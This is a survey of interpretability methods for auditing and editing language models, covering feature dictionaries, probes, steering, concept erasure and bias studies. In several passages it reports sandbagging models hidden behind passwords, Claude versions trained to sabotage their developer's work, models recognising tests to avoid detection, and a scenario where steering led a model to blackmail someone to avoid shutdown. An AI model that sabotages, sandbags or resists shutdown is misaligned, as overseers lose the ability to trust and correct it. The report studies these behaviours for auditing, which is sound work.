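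Even with a relevant clue, an agent may not think of the right hypothesis. One test model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the given test cases. The dictionary listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Agents also misinterpreted behavioural evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, agents mistook this for sycophancy.

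Some of this is probably because the agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards. A stronger agent might make better use of the same evidence. The dictionary tool was also very limited, because it returned a fixed list of features from 50 standard prompts at one layer, and the agent couldn't choose the prompts. In the Claude 3.5 Haiku game, the dictionary had its clearest advantage when the auditor started from an odd answer and looked up the features active in it. AuditBench's agent couldn't do this, so its poor results with the dictionary are mainly evidence against giving an agent a long list of features and leaving it to guess.

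Other internal tools have done better elsewhere. For example, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues helped agents audit the Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite work by Minder and colleagues, in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the training data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. Minder and colleagues also found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, so both results may overstate how well these tools find faults that arise more diffusely.

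### When some of the suspects are sound

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted fault, so the benchmark can't show how often an agent would report a fault in a sound model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include sound models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during tests, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards.

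A red team at AISI and its partners prepared five models. Two did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The rules required the password to raise accuracy by at least 10 percentage points, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. The other three performed normally, but the red team had given models odd habits as decoys, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

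A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming and on which tests. The team read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to detect deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two that were underperforming and wrongly flagging the three that weren't. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

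The black-box methods failed partly because the red team had trained the underperforming models to imitate a real weaker model, including the probabilities it gave to different answers. The probes did better and correctly indicated deception in one underperforming model across many tests. But they also responded to the decoy habits, so the team using them couldn't tell which positive results to trust.

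In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct example from a test restored both underperforming models to their full ability. But it sometimes also improved models that weren't underperforming, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, since they don't need to detect it first.

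The researchers tried dictionaries only after the game, when they knew which models were faulty. The results looked promising, but they found no strong evidence that the blue team would have won with dictionaries. Someone who knows which model is faulty can search thousands of features for one that seems suspicious. An auditor needs to know how often sound models would yield features that look just as suspicious, and such a search is a poor way to find out.

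The game was deliberately hard. The red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, as a malicious developer might. A model that instead decided to underperform through its own reasoning might reveal this in what it wrote. The researchers couldn't estimate detection rates because they had one blue team and only ten models, including those from a practice round.

Auditors did much better on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work, without training them to hide it. They added two benign versions for comparison. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who reviews Anthropic's real audits before release, then had two hours to judge the models without knowing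 which were saboteurs. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for all three saboteurs and below 50% for both benign models.

The agent alone would have caught only one of the three. It almost always flagged the other two models' sabotage when scoring individual transcripts. One of these models had written in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic. But the agent left this out of its overall summary, and the two models' average scores looked no worse than those of the benign versions. Bowman caught them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

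This audit was purely behavioural, so it provides no direct comparison with feature tools. But it shows that a few hours of careful reading can make a large difference when a model isn't trying to hide. Treutlein and colleagues suggest next testing subtler sabotage, models trained to conceal it, and models that recognise tests.

### Dictionary features against ordinary probes

An auditor who already knows which property to look for can train a probe on the activation h or on the dictionary's code z. If the dictionary has a feature for that property, a probe on z only has to find that one entry, so it might need fewer labelled examples and be harder to mislead. But z is computed from h, so it can't contain any information that h lacks, and it leaves out the reconstruction error.

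Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared dictionary probes with standard classifiers on 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. For each question, they picked 16 or 128 dictionary features by the contrastive method that *Qwen-Scope* describes, and trained probes on those. They also trained five kinds of standard classifier on the activations of Gemma 2 9B. In most of the tests, they picked the best method for each question on one set of examples and measured its accuracy on another, because the best of many dictionary probes might otherwise have won by luck. They then checked whether adding dictionary probes to the candidates improved the result.

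Adding dictionary probes did not improve the results. With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 questions, and including these probes made the average result slightly worse. They brought no consistent gain when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. When some labels were wrong, they did no better in a direct comparison with logistic regression, a simple standard classifier.

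Dictionary probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, for example when they were in another language. This matters for audits because a released model will receive inputs unlike the examples used to train its monitor. One probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one with a label about materials for scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved that probe slightly.

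*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tests neurons instead of dictionary features. It selects neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then uses them to detect harmful text without training. The neurons generally beat keyword search, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually beat the neurons. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An auditor who has labelled examples of a fault should therefore probably start by training a classifier. Features and neurons are more useful when the fault is still unknown.

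### What researchers conclude

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think the search for mechanisms has produced almost nothing in more than a decade. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the maps barely changed when they set some of the network's layers to random values.
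- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning, but the pattern vanished when researchers tried a different set of texts.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-weight model that perform one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that such failures are to be expected. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out nearly all of that, including the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could probably do the same job.

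This is a strong argument against certifying a whole model based on a short explanation. It applies less to an auditor tracing one fault, because an explanation of why a model puts chocolate in omelettes can be correct without covering anything else. Cammarata also disputes the pessimism about mechanisms and reports that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights.

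Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which works with a network's activations. It finds and changes patterns spread across many neurons, such as one for honesty, without trying to explain how the network produces them. Many probes and steering methods fit that description.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a change of course by a team that had itself worked on mechanisms. The team spent much of 2024 on dictionaries and judged them mainly by sparsity and reconstruction error. It came to regret this because nobody knew how low the error had to be for any practical purpose. The team now chooses problems with measurable results, such as finding a test model's planted goal, and tries simple methods first. It still considers dictionaries good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but prefers to collect labelled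 examples when the target is known.

In the post's main example, internal access found more than questioning did. Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from the activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionary features worked no better. The 8% could include misbehaviour that the steering caused, and Google DeepMind's team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty.

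Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on understanding networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

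But Lindsey also thinks internal tools have become more urgent because written reasoning has become weaker evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Investigations of real incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

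Nobody in this debate now insists on explaining a whole network before using internal tools, but researchers disagree about how much effort to put into studying mechanisms. Hendrycks and Hiscott would reduce that effort and plan on the assumption that it will fail. Google DeepMind's team sees full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and would judge it by its results on practical tasks. Anthropic's team does applied work and continues basic research on how models reason and generalise.

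A better experiment could partly answer this question by giving two groups of auditors the same time and budget to examine a mix of faulty and sound models, while letting only one group read activations. The faults should come from ordinary training, because planted ones tend to leave traces that make them easier to find. If the group with activations found more faults without wrongly flagging more sound models, that would be good evidence for internal tools. Researchers would also have to compare auditors who use dictionaries and circuits with auditors who use only probes and simple steering to find out whether studying mechanisms is worth the effort.

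If Lindsey's argument about urgency is right, the advantage of reading activations should grow as written reasoning becomes less informative. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison on successive models to test this. AuditBench gives no sign of such a trend so far, since its white-box tools did worst, relative to ordinary chat, on the models trained most strongly not to confess. But those models had only learned not to admit to a behaviour, and a model that can plan without writing anything down may be a different problem.

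## How is a fault edited out, and what else does the edit change?

Developers usually remove a fault by training the model further. Anthropic, for example, lowered Mythos 5's score for biased reasoning by retraining a copy of the model on a wider set of exercises. But training adjusts a huge number of weights at once, and nobody can tell in advance which other behaviours will change. A feature-level edit is meant to change only the pattern behind the fault, either in the activations while the model runs or permanently in the weights. These edits often remove the unwanted behaviour, but it is much less clear that they leave other behaviours unchanged or remove the underlying cause.

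### Adding, clamping and ablating

Besides steering with a feature or ablating it, an engineer can clamp it to a fixed strength. If d is the feature's direction and z its strength in the dictionary's code, the three edits are:

adding: h̃ = h + αd

clamping: h̃ = h + (c − z)d

ablating: h̃ = h − zd

Adding pushes every activation by the same amount, α. Clamping replaces the strength that the encoder found with a fixed strength, c, so the size of the change depends on the input. Ablation is clamping with c = 0. If the encoder finds a strength of 3, ablation subtracts 3d, and clamping to −2 subtracts 5d.

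In the best-known early demonstration, in 2024, Anthropic strengthened a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began talking about the bridge. Such examples led the company to try using the method to reduce social bias, according to its *Evaluating feature steering* (2024).

Engineers often remove something by clamping its feature to a negative value instead of zero. The example of three directions in a plane shows why. For w₁ + w₂, the encoder gave the first feature a strength of 0.5, so ablating it left half of w₁ in place. Repeating the ablation doesn't help, because the encoder then returns zero for that feature. Clamping the feature to −0.5 subtracts all of w₁ and leaves w₂, as intended.

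The same clamp goes wrong on other inputs. The three directions add up to zero, so −0.5w₁ is the same activation as 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃. An edit that subtracts too much of the first feature therefore inserts the other two:

| Activation | Strength found for the first feature | After ablation | After clamping to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 (correct) | 0.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ |
| w₁ + w₂ | 0.5 | 0.5w₁ + w₂ | w₂ (correct) |
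| w₂ | 0 | w₂ (correct) | 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ |

A conditional clamp, which acts only where the feature is already active, would fix the last row but not the first. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) applied such a clamp to Gemma 2 2B. The clamp reduced the model's ability to answer questions used as a proxy for knowledge of weapons of mass destruction, while preserving its performance on harmless questions. Directions in a real network overlap much less than these three, so the errors on any one feature should be smaller. But an engineer working on a real network has no correct answers to check the results against.

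### Deleting what is irrelevant to a task

Suppose someone trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, and in the training data every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The classifier can label every training example correctly by detecting gender alone. The normal remedy is to add biographies of female professors and male nurses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) instead used a person's judgement about which features matter.

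They began by finding the classifier's circuit, the set of connected features that carry out the behaviour. For each feature they estimated how much an output measure m would change if they set the feature to zero:

effect = m(feature at 0) − m(feature at z) ≈ −z × (average slope of m between 0 and z)

They took the slope at ten points between the two values. This is more accurate than the single slope OpenAI's later attribution method uses, but it takes more computation. They also included the dictionaries' reconstruction errors in the circuit to show how much of a behaviour passes through parts of the activations that nobody can interpret. Those errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations.

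The researchers first tested the method on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million weights. Fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it. The comparison favors the features, since each error term is a list of numbers and can carry a lot of information. When the researchers wanted a circuit small enough to annotate by hand, they settled for one with 86 parts that accounted for about a fifth of the performance.

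For the classifier, a reviewer read the features in the circuit and deleted those unrelated to profession. The researchers then measured the result on balanced data, which included all four combinations of gender and profession. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

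| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features deleted, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons deleted, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited and retrained classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on data that included female professors and male nurses, though it had seen neither. Choosing the features by human judgement also gave higher accuracy for the worst group than choosing them with the balanced data, which gave 62.9%.

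Gender was also a favourable test case, because it is easy to recognise in a feature's top texts and plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a professor. A feature for part-time work or career breaks would be harder to classify, because it carries information about a person's job and also correlates with gender. Marks and colleagues could confirm that the edit worked because they had balanced test data. The method is intended for auditors without such data, who can make the same edit but can't measure whether it succeeded.

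### Making the edit permanent

An edit to the activations works only while the software that applies it is running. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without that software, and a hospital or bank that installs the model might do so by accident. An edit to the weights is present in every copy of the edited model.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, turns a feature into a weight change in image classifiers. The last layer of such a network calculates a score for each class by multiplying each number xⱼ in the activation by a weight wᵢⱼ and adding up the results. To suppress a feature, the method shrinks these weights:

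w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ × max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

Here cⱼ is the jth entry of the feature's direction and α is the strength of the edit. The edit doesn't change the weights of numbers that the feature doesn't use, and as α increases, it removes the weights of the most heavily used numbers first. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature instead.

Flovik also asks how large α must be to bring a class's score to zero, ignoring the constant that the network adds for each class. For small edits the answer is approximately

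α_crit ≈ (sum of wᵢⱼxⱼ) ÷ (sum of |cⱼ|wᵢⱼxⱼ)

For example, suppose two numbers contribute 2 and 1 to the score for "church", and the church feature's direction has entries of 0.8 and 0.6. The estimate is 3 ÷ (1.6 + 0.6), or about 1.4. The true value is about 1.7, because the first weight reaches zero at α = 1.25 and can't fall any further, so only the second can lower the score after that. The threshold is also a useful diagnostic, because a low value means that the network's recognition of a class depends heavily on one feature.

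Flovik tried the method on ResNet-18, a standard image network, using a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes. Suppressing the church feature cut the network's accuracy on churches to almost zero and left the other classes relatively unaffected. The network's label for a photograph containing both a church and a golf ball changed from "church" to "golf ball". The edits also worked on an image transformer. They affected other classes more on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes share more features. This is expected because the formula shrinks the weights on a given number by the same proportion for every class.

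Two existing methods suppressed a class about as well as SALVE: ordinary steering with the same dictionary, and ROME, which was developed to correct single facts in language models. SALVE's advantage is therefore that its edit is permanent and adjustable, and there is little evidence that it is more precise.

### Removing a concept from a language model

PISCES does something similar for everything a language model knows about a concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that an MLP block's output is a weighted sum,

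MLP(h) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is a fixed list of numbers, stored in the weights, that the neuron adds when it is active. A dictionary trained on the block's outputs can therefore break down each vᵢ as well. The method has four steps:

1. Calculate which words each feature's direction makes more or less likely, and keep the features whose words mostly belong to the concept. A person checks the selection.
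2. Run every vᵢ through the encoder to get its strength, mᵢ, on each of these features. If M is the largest strength that any neuron has on a feature, select the neurons for which mᵢ ≥ τM.
3. In the selected neurons, replace mᵢ with −μM. This is a negative clamp, applied once to the weights instead of at every token.
4. Decode the result and write it back into the model in place of vᵢ.

The settings τ and μ control how many neurons the edit changes and how strongly it changes them. Editing every neuron would be a mistake because each decoded vector contains some reconstruction error, and these errors add up.

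Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased 11 concepts, one at a time, from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked 50 open questions about each concept and others about similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. They also retrained each edited model on text about the erased concept, after removing the answers to the test questions from that text. If the model then answers those questions again, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The table compares PISCES with RMU and ELM, two leading methods that remove knowledge through further training. Every figure is a percentage of the original model's score.

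| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | General knowledge | Erased concept after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |

On Llama, PISCES and RMU perform almost equally well before retraining. Retraining restores nearly everything RMU removed, whereas after PISCES it restores about two-thirds of what the model originally knew. Editing features therefore seems to remove more of the stored knowledge than training does, but a lot of it survives. The model also loses about an eighth of its performance on similar subjects, which may be more than an operator would guess from its almost perfect general-knowledge score.

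Erasure worked best when the dictionary had features that closely matched the concept, as it did for golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland. It worked worse for uranium, for which the dictionary had no such features. This is a concern for safety because uranium is the concept most like the knowledge that developers want to remove. Erasing concepts that needed many features also tended to remove more of the model's general knowledge. These correlations are rough because they come from only 11 concepts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that PISCES edits only MLP blocks, while attention blocks may store some knowledge too.

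### How precise are the edits?

An edit is precise if it changes the target behaviour a lot and the rest of the model little. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested whether edits to dictionary features are more precise in this sense. They targeted refusal because a single direction is known to control much of it. In Gemma 2 9B, they ablated between 50 and 3,200 of the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction, and compared this with steering along the direction itself.

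Such a comparison is easy to get wrong because a weak edit always looks harmless. Luo and colleagues therefore compared edits that changed the activations by the same total amount, and the dictionary did better. But they ablated features at one layer and steered at all of them. A push spread evenly over 40 layers is only a fortieth as strong at each one, so the two edits weren't equally strong per layer.

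When Luo and colleagues steered only at the dictionary's layer, the result reversed. Steering changed the model's behaviour more than dictionary edits did at every size of disturbance, by up to 29 percentage points, and large dictionary edits did more damage to general ability. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, the dictionary had a large lead over steering spread across all layers, but without a single-layer comparison, it is unclear whether that lead would hold.

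They also found that strong ablation sometimes produced garbled text, which an automated judge labelled as harmful compliance even though it was useless. The researchers counted an answer only if it was also coherent, and checked the main results with a second judge. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, the second judge didn't confirm most of the apparent effect, and the model's reasoning had collapsed. A developer who relied on one judge could have mistaken a broken model for a successfully edited one.

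Another challenge came from *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that measures how well different methods make a model work a given concept into its answers. Simple baselines steered better than dictionary features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*, arguing that the benchmark used poorly chosen features. When they selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure, the dictionary came close to the benchmark's reference method, which trains a small add-on set of weights for each concept.

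Both results can be right. A dictionary seems to contain directions that steer well, but its users can't reliably identify them from the default labels. The remedy requires labelled examples, which weakens the argument that dictionaries are useful because they need none. An engineer with such examples could steer without a dictionary, using the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples. A dictionary would still be useful for finding features that nobody knew to look for.

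### Which features steer at all

Picking the right feature is hard because two features that look alike can have different effects. In an example from a May 2026 Anthropic note, a model asked for the colour of grass in one word answers "Green", and at least two features for green are active. Their most typical texts are similar, and so are the words they promote. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

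The researchers explained the difference by looking at which later features each of the two tends to influence. The one that had no effect in the first test leads to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes in software. When they asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature did change the answer, from the code for green to the code for blue.

They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one affected the answer. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5:

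| What Opus 4.7 could see | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate the feature most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The model did little better than chance when given only the texts, which are what most labels are based on. Information about later features helped, but the model would still often have chosen wrongly. Ten groups is a small sample, and the researchers selected them to be confusing, so ordinary cases may be easier.

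The same method helped with a more serious behaviour. In a test where an assistant could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, Claude Haiku 4.5 normally identifies the scenario as a test and refuses. Among several features related to desperation, most led to features about discussing it, and only one led to features about acting on it. Strengthening that one made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the others had no effect. Suppressing one of the others as a precaution would therefore not have helped.

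### Hidden or removed

Developers use methods called unlearning to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, then check the result by asking it questions on the subject. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report on the research, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning.

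Tests of unlearning typically mention a person or thing by name. *ShadowBench* (2026) also tests associations that don't depend on the name. In Qwen3-8B, three unlearning methods reduced accuracy on these indirect questions from 100% to between 58% and 69%, while accuracy on unrelated control questions fell to about 75%. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell to 35–40% on the indirect questions and 36–52% on the control questions. Llama seems to have forgotten more mainly because the methods did more general damage to it.

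*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without changing the weights, and as erased otherwise. By this definition, unlearning methods such as RMU count as erasure. The paper's internal readout of what a model knows supports this, since after unlearning it falls to the level found for facts the model never learned. The paper accepts that light retraining can restore some of the knowledge, but doesn't treat that as evidence of concealment.

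Part of this disagreement is about words, and the rest depends on who might try to recover the knowledge. Knowledge that no prompt can recover is gone for practical purposes if people can only send prompts to a model on the developer's servers, but not if they can download the model and bring the knowledge back with an hour of training. The evidence also conflicts to some extent, since a model that ranks the right answer first still has some access to it without retraining. The studies tested different models and measured knowledge differently, and nine of the 23 models in the cybersecurity study didn't show the pattern.

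Features don't obviously solve the problem. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues that unlearning with dictionaries or steering can stop a model from expressing information without removing it from the activations, because these methods assume that the information sits in a few identifiable places. The paper offers this as a conjecture about existing methods in general. The half-removed feature in the three-direction example is a small instance of such incomplete removal.

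Hiding dangerous knowledge in a model can still be worthwhile, as long as nobody mistakes it for removal. A developer who believes the knowledge is gone may release the weights or drop a filter that blocks questions about it.

### How engineers use steering

Results on benchmarks don't show how people behave when they have these controls in front of them. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a web tool for debugging CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only one of them had used steering before. The tool listed the features that contributed most to a prediction, and let the user rescale each one from its original strength z:

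z′ = z(1 + m), with m between −1 and 1

At m = −1 the feature disappears, and at m = 1 it doubles.

Each session lasted about 40 minutes and covered two known faults. In the first, the model based its prediction on the words written on an object rather than on the object itself. In the second, replacing a man in a picture with a woman moved the model's prediction towards a lower-status profession. The participants first saw only the features and their contributions, and got the steering controls once they had a hypothesis or had stopped making progress.

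Seven of the eight participants identified the problem with written words, and all eight identified the gender bias. With steering, everyone corrected both faults, including participants who hadn't worked out what the fault was or which feature was responsible. If someone can turn features down until the right answer appears without understanding why the model was wrong, a corrected prediction is poor evidence of a correct diagnosis. The tool also displayed the true answer, which an engineer investigating a real complaint may not have.

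Seven participants relied mainly on suppressing features. Six based their trust on how the model responded, and not just on whether an explanation sounded plausible. That is sensible, but they saw the model's response to only one image. Several doubted that a fix for one image would carry over to the next, and worried about ripple effects, in which one correction disturbs other predictions. They had reason to worry about ripple effects, because a feature for "woman" was among the largest contributors in both tasks. Removing it to correct the job predictions would have changed predictions in the other task too.

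The study is small, and participants always used the steering controls second, so some of their progress may have come from practice. Labarta and colleagues also cite earlier work in which only 10–15% of CLIP's features could meaningfully steer the model. An engineer with a fault less suited to steering might find that none of the available controls affects it.

### What to test again

Test results from before an edit don't carry over to the edited model, because the edit may have changed behaviour that the tests covered. By the rule of three, showing that the edited model fails on fewer than one input in 10,000 takes about 30,000 new random trials without a failure. Few developers will repeat every test after a small correction, so it matters which behaviours they test first.

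Testers should first check whether the fault is gone, using inputs that played no part in designing the edit. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports that a model can appear to have forgotten something on standard tests when changed questions and strategic prompts indicate otherwise. Testers should therefore rephrase questions, approach the subject indirectly, and look at the probabilities the model assigns to different answers as well as the answer it chooses. They should also train a new probe on the edited model's activations rather than rely on the dictionary that guided the edit.

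The next tests cover behaviour closely related to the fault. PISCES reduced Llama's general knowledge by less than 1% but its performance on similar subjects by 12%, and a broad benchmark would have missed nearly all of the larger drop. After an edit meant to stop a hiring model from using gender, testers would want to check whether its treatment of age or ethnicity has shifted, and whether qualifications still count as much as before.

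People also need to read what the edited model writes, because multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues found this in *Ghost Hunt*, where they tried to use steering to switch off backdoors (planted behaviours that a secret trigger sets off) in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. An edit also needs to be compared with random edits of the same size, because if those reduce the fault as much, the choice of feature contributed nothing. In their experiments, a direction taken from a published probe for such backdoors worked no better than random directions, and no single steering edit disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who suspects a backdoor normally doesn't know the trigger.

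An edit to the weights can also affect the safeguards around a model. A deception probe, for example, was trained on the old activations, and a change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer. The developer should remeasure the probe's detection and false alarm rates, and check that the dictionary still reconstructs the edited model's activations as well as before. If the edit runs alongside the model instead, someone has to confirm that every installed copy applies it.

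An edited model should be tested again after any further training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) attributes the weakness of unlearning to changes in weights that general abilities also use, and cites work in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data restored the knowledge a model was supposed to have lost. A hospital that adapts an edited model to its own records could undo the repair even if those records are unrelated to the fault, and would only find out by testing for the fault again.

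## What has been found in medicine and hiring?

Doctors who use a diagnostic model are well placed to notice its mistakes, but few of them could trace a mistake to a feature or edit it out. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, proposes a system that would do this for them. In the main example, a patient complains of fatigue and the model suggests iron deficiency. The family doctor asks why. The system reads the model's activations and replies that the model associated fatigue with iron deficiency, which is common in the patient's age group and fits the other symptoms. But the doctor knows that this patient belongs to a smaller group in which iron deficiency looks different, and tells the system so. An AI agent then takes five steps:

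1. It turns the doctor's objection into a hypothesis about which parts of the model hold the wrong assumption.
2. It locates the features, neurons or circuits responsible.
3. It tries several editing methods, predicts their side effects and picks the one that should do the least damage.
4. It changes the model's weights, which makes the correction permanent.
5. It checks that the correction works for similar patients and that the model still considers iron deficiency for everyone else.

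This is a research agenda, not a working product. The last step may be the hardest. In another example, a doctor objects that hair colour is affecting a recommendation about surgery. The agent adjusts the weights until that influence no longer appears in the answers of an investigator model, which is trained to answer questions about activations. Using the same investigator to test the repair would be a weak check, much like testing an ablation with the dictionary used to guide it.

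A permanent correction is also risky if it is wrong. Barez describes a patient with a cough and breathlessness after a long flight. The model suggests a lung infection, but Barez presents jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. Breathlessness after a long flight is a well-known warning sign of a blood clot in the lungs, so an edit that pushed the model towards jet lag could endanger the next patient with those symptoms.

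### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tested whether a dictionary could expose and remove the influence of a patient's race on a model. They used ready-made dictionaries for two Gemma 2 chat models, with 2 and 9 billion weights. They first trained a probe to predict whether a patient was Black or white from the features active on the patient's hospital discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race, so the probe had to rely mostly on other clues.

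In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African American identity. It responded to the words "Black" and "African American", and to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, prison, gunshot wounds and fights with the police.

The researchers then steered the models with this feature while asking whether each of 500 patients was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with features for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The models' explanations never gave race as a reason.

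These numbers are striking but hard to interpret, because the feature also responds to gunshot wounds. Strengthening it may therefore add something about violence as well as race. The experiment shows that the feature connects race and violence, but not how much a patient's race alone would change the answer.

Ablating the feature worked well on a simple task. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent a patient with a given condition and counted how many of the 500 invented patients were Black:

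| Condition | Unedited model | Prompt warning against stereotypes | Feature ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

It hardly worked on more realistic tasks. In these, the models read case descriptions that differed only in the patient's race and judged whether the patient was at risk of a condition or should get pain medication. For fibroids, the larger model's odds of answering "yes" were about 1.7 times as high for Black patients. In the other four comparisons, the odds differed by roughly 15–20%, and not always in the same direction. The smaller model was more likely to recommend pain medication for Black patients, while the larger one was less likely to.

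Ahsan and Wallace ablated every race-related feature they could find, seven in one model and nine in the other. This made no difference in three of the five comparisons, and for fibroids it lowered the odds ratio only from about 1.7 to 1.6. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five, though it overcorrected in the cocaine comparison. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in longer, more complicated cases, information about race may be spread across features that also carry clinical information.

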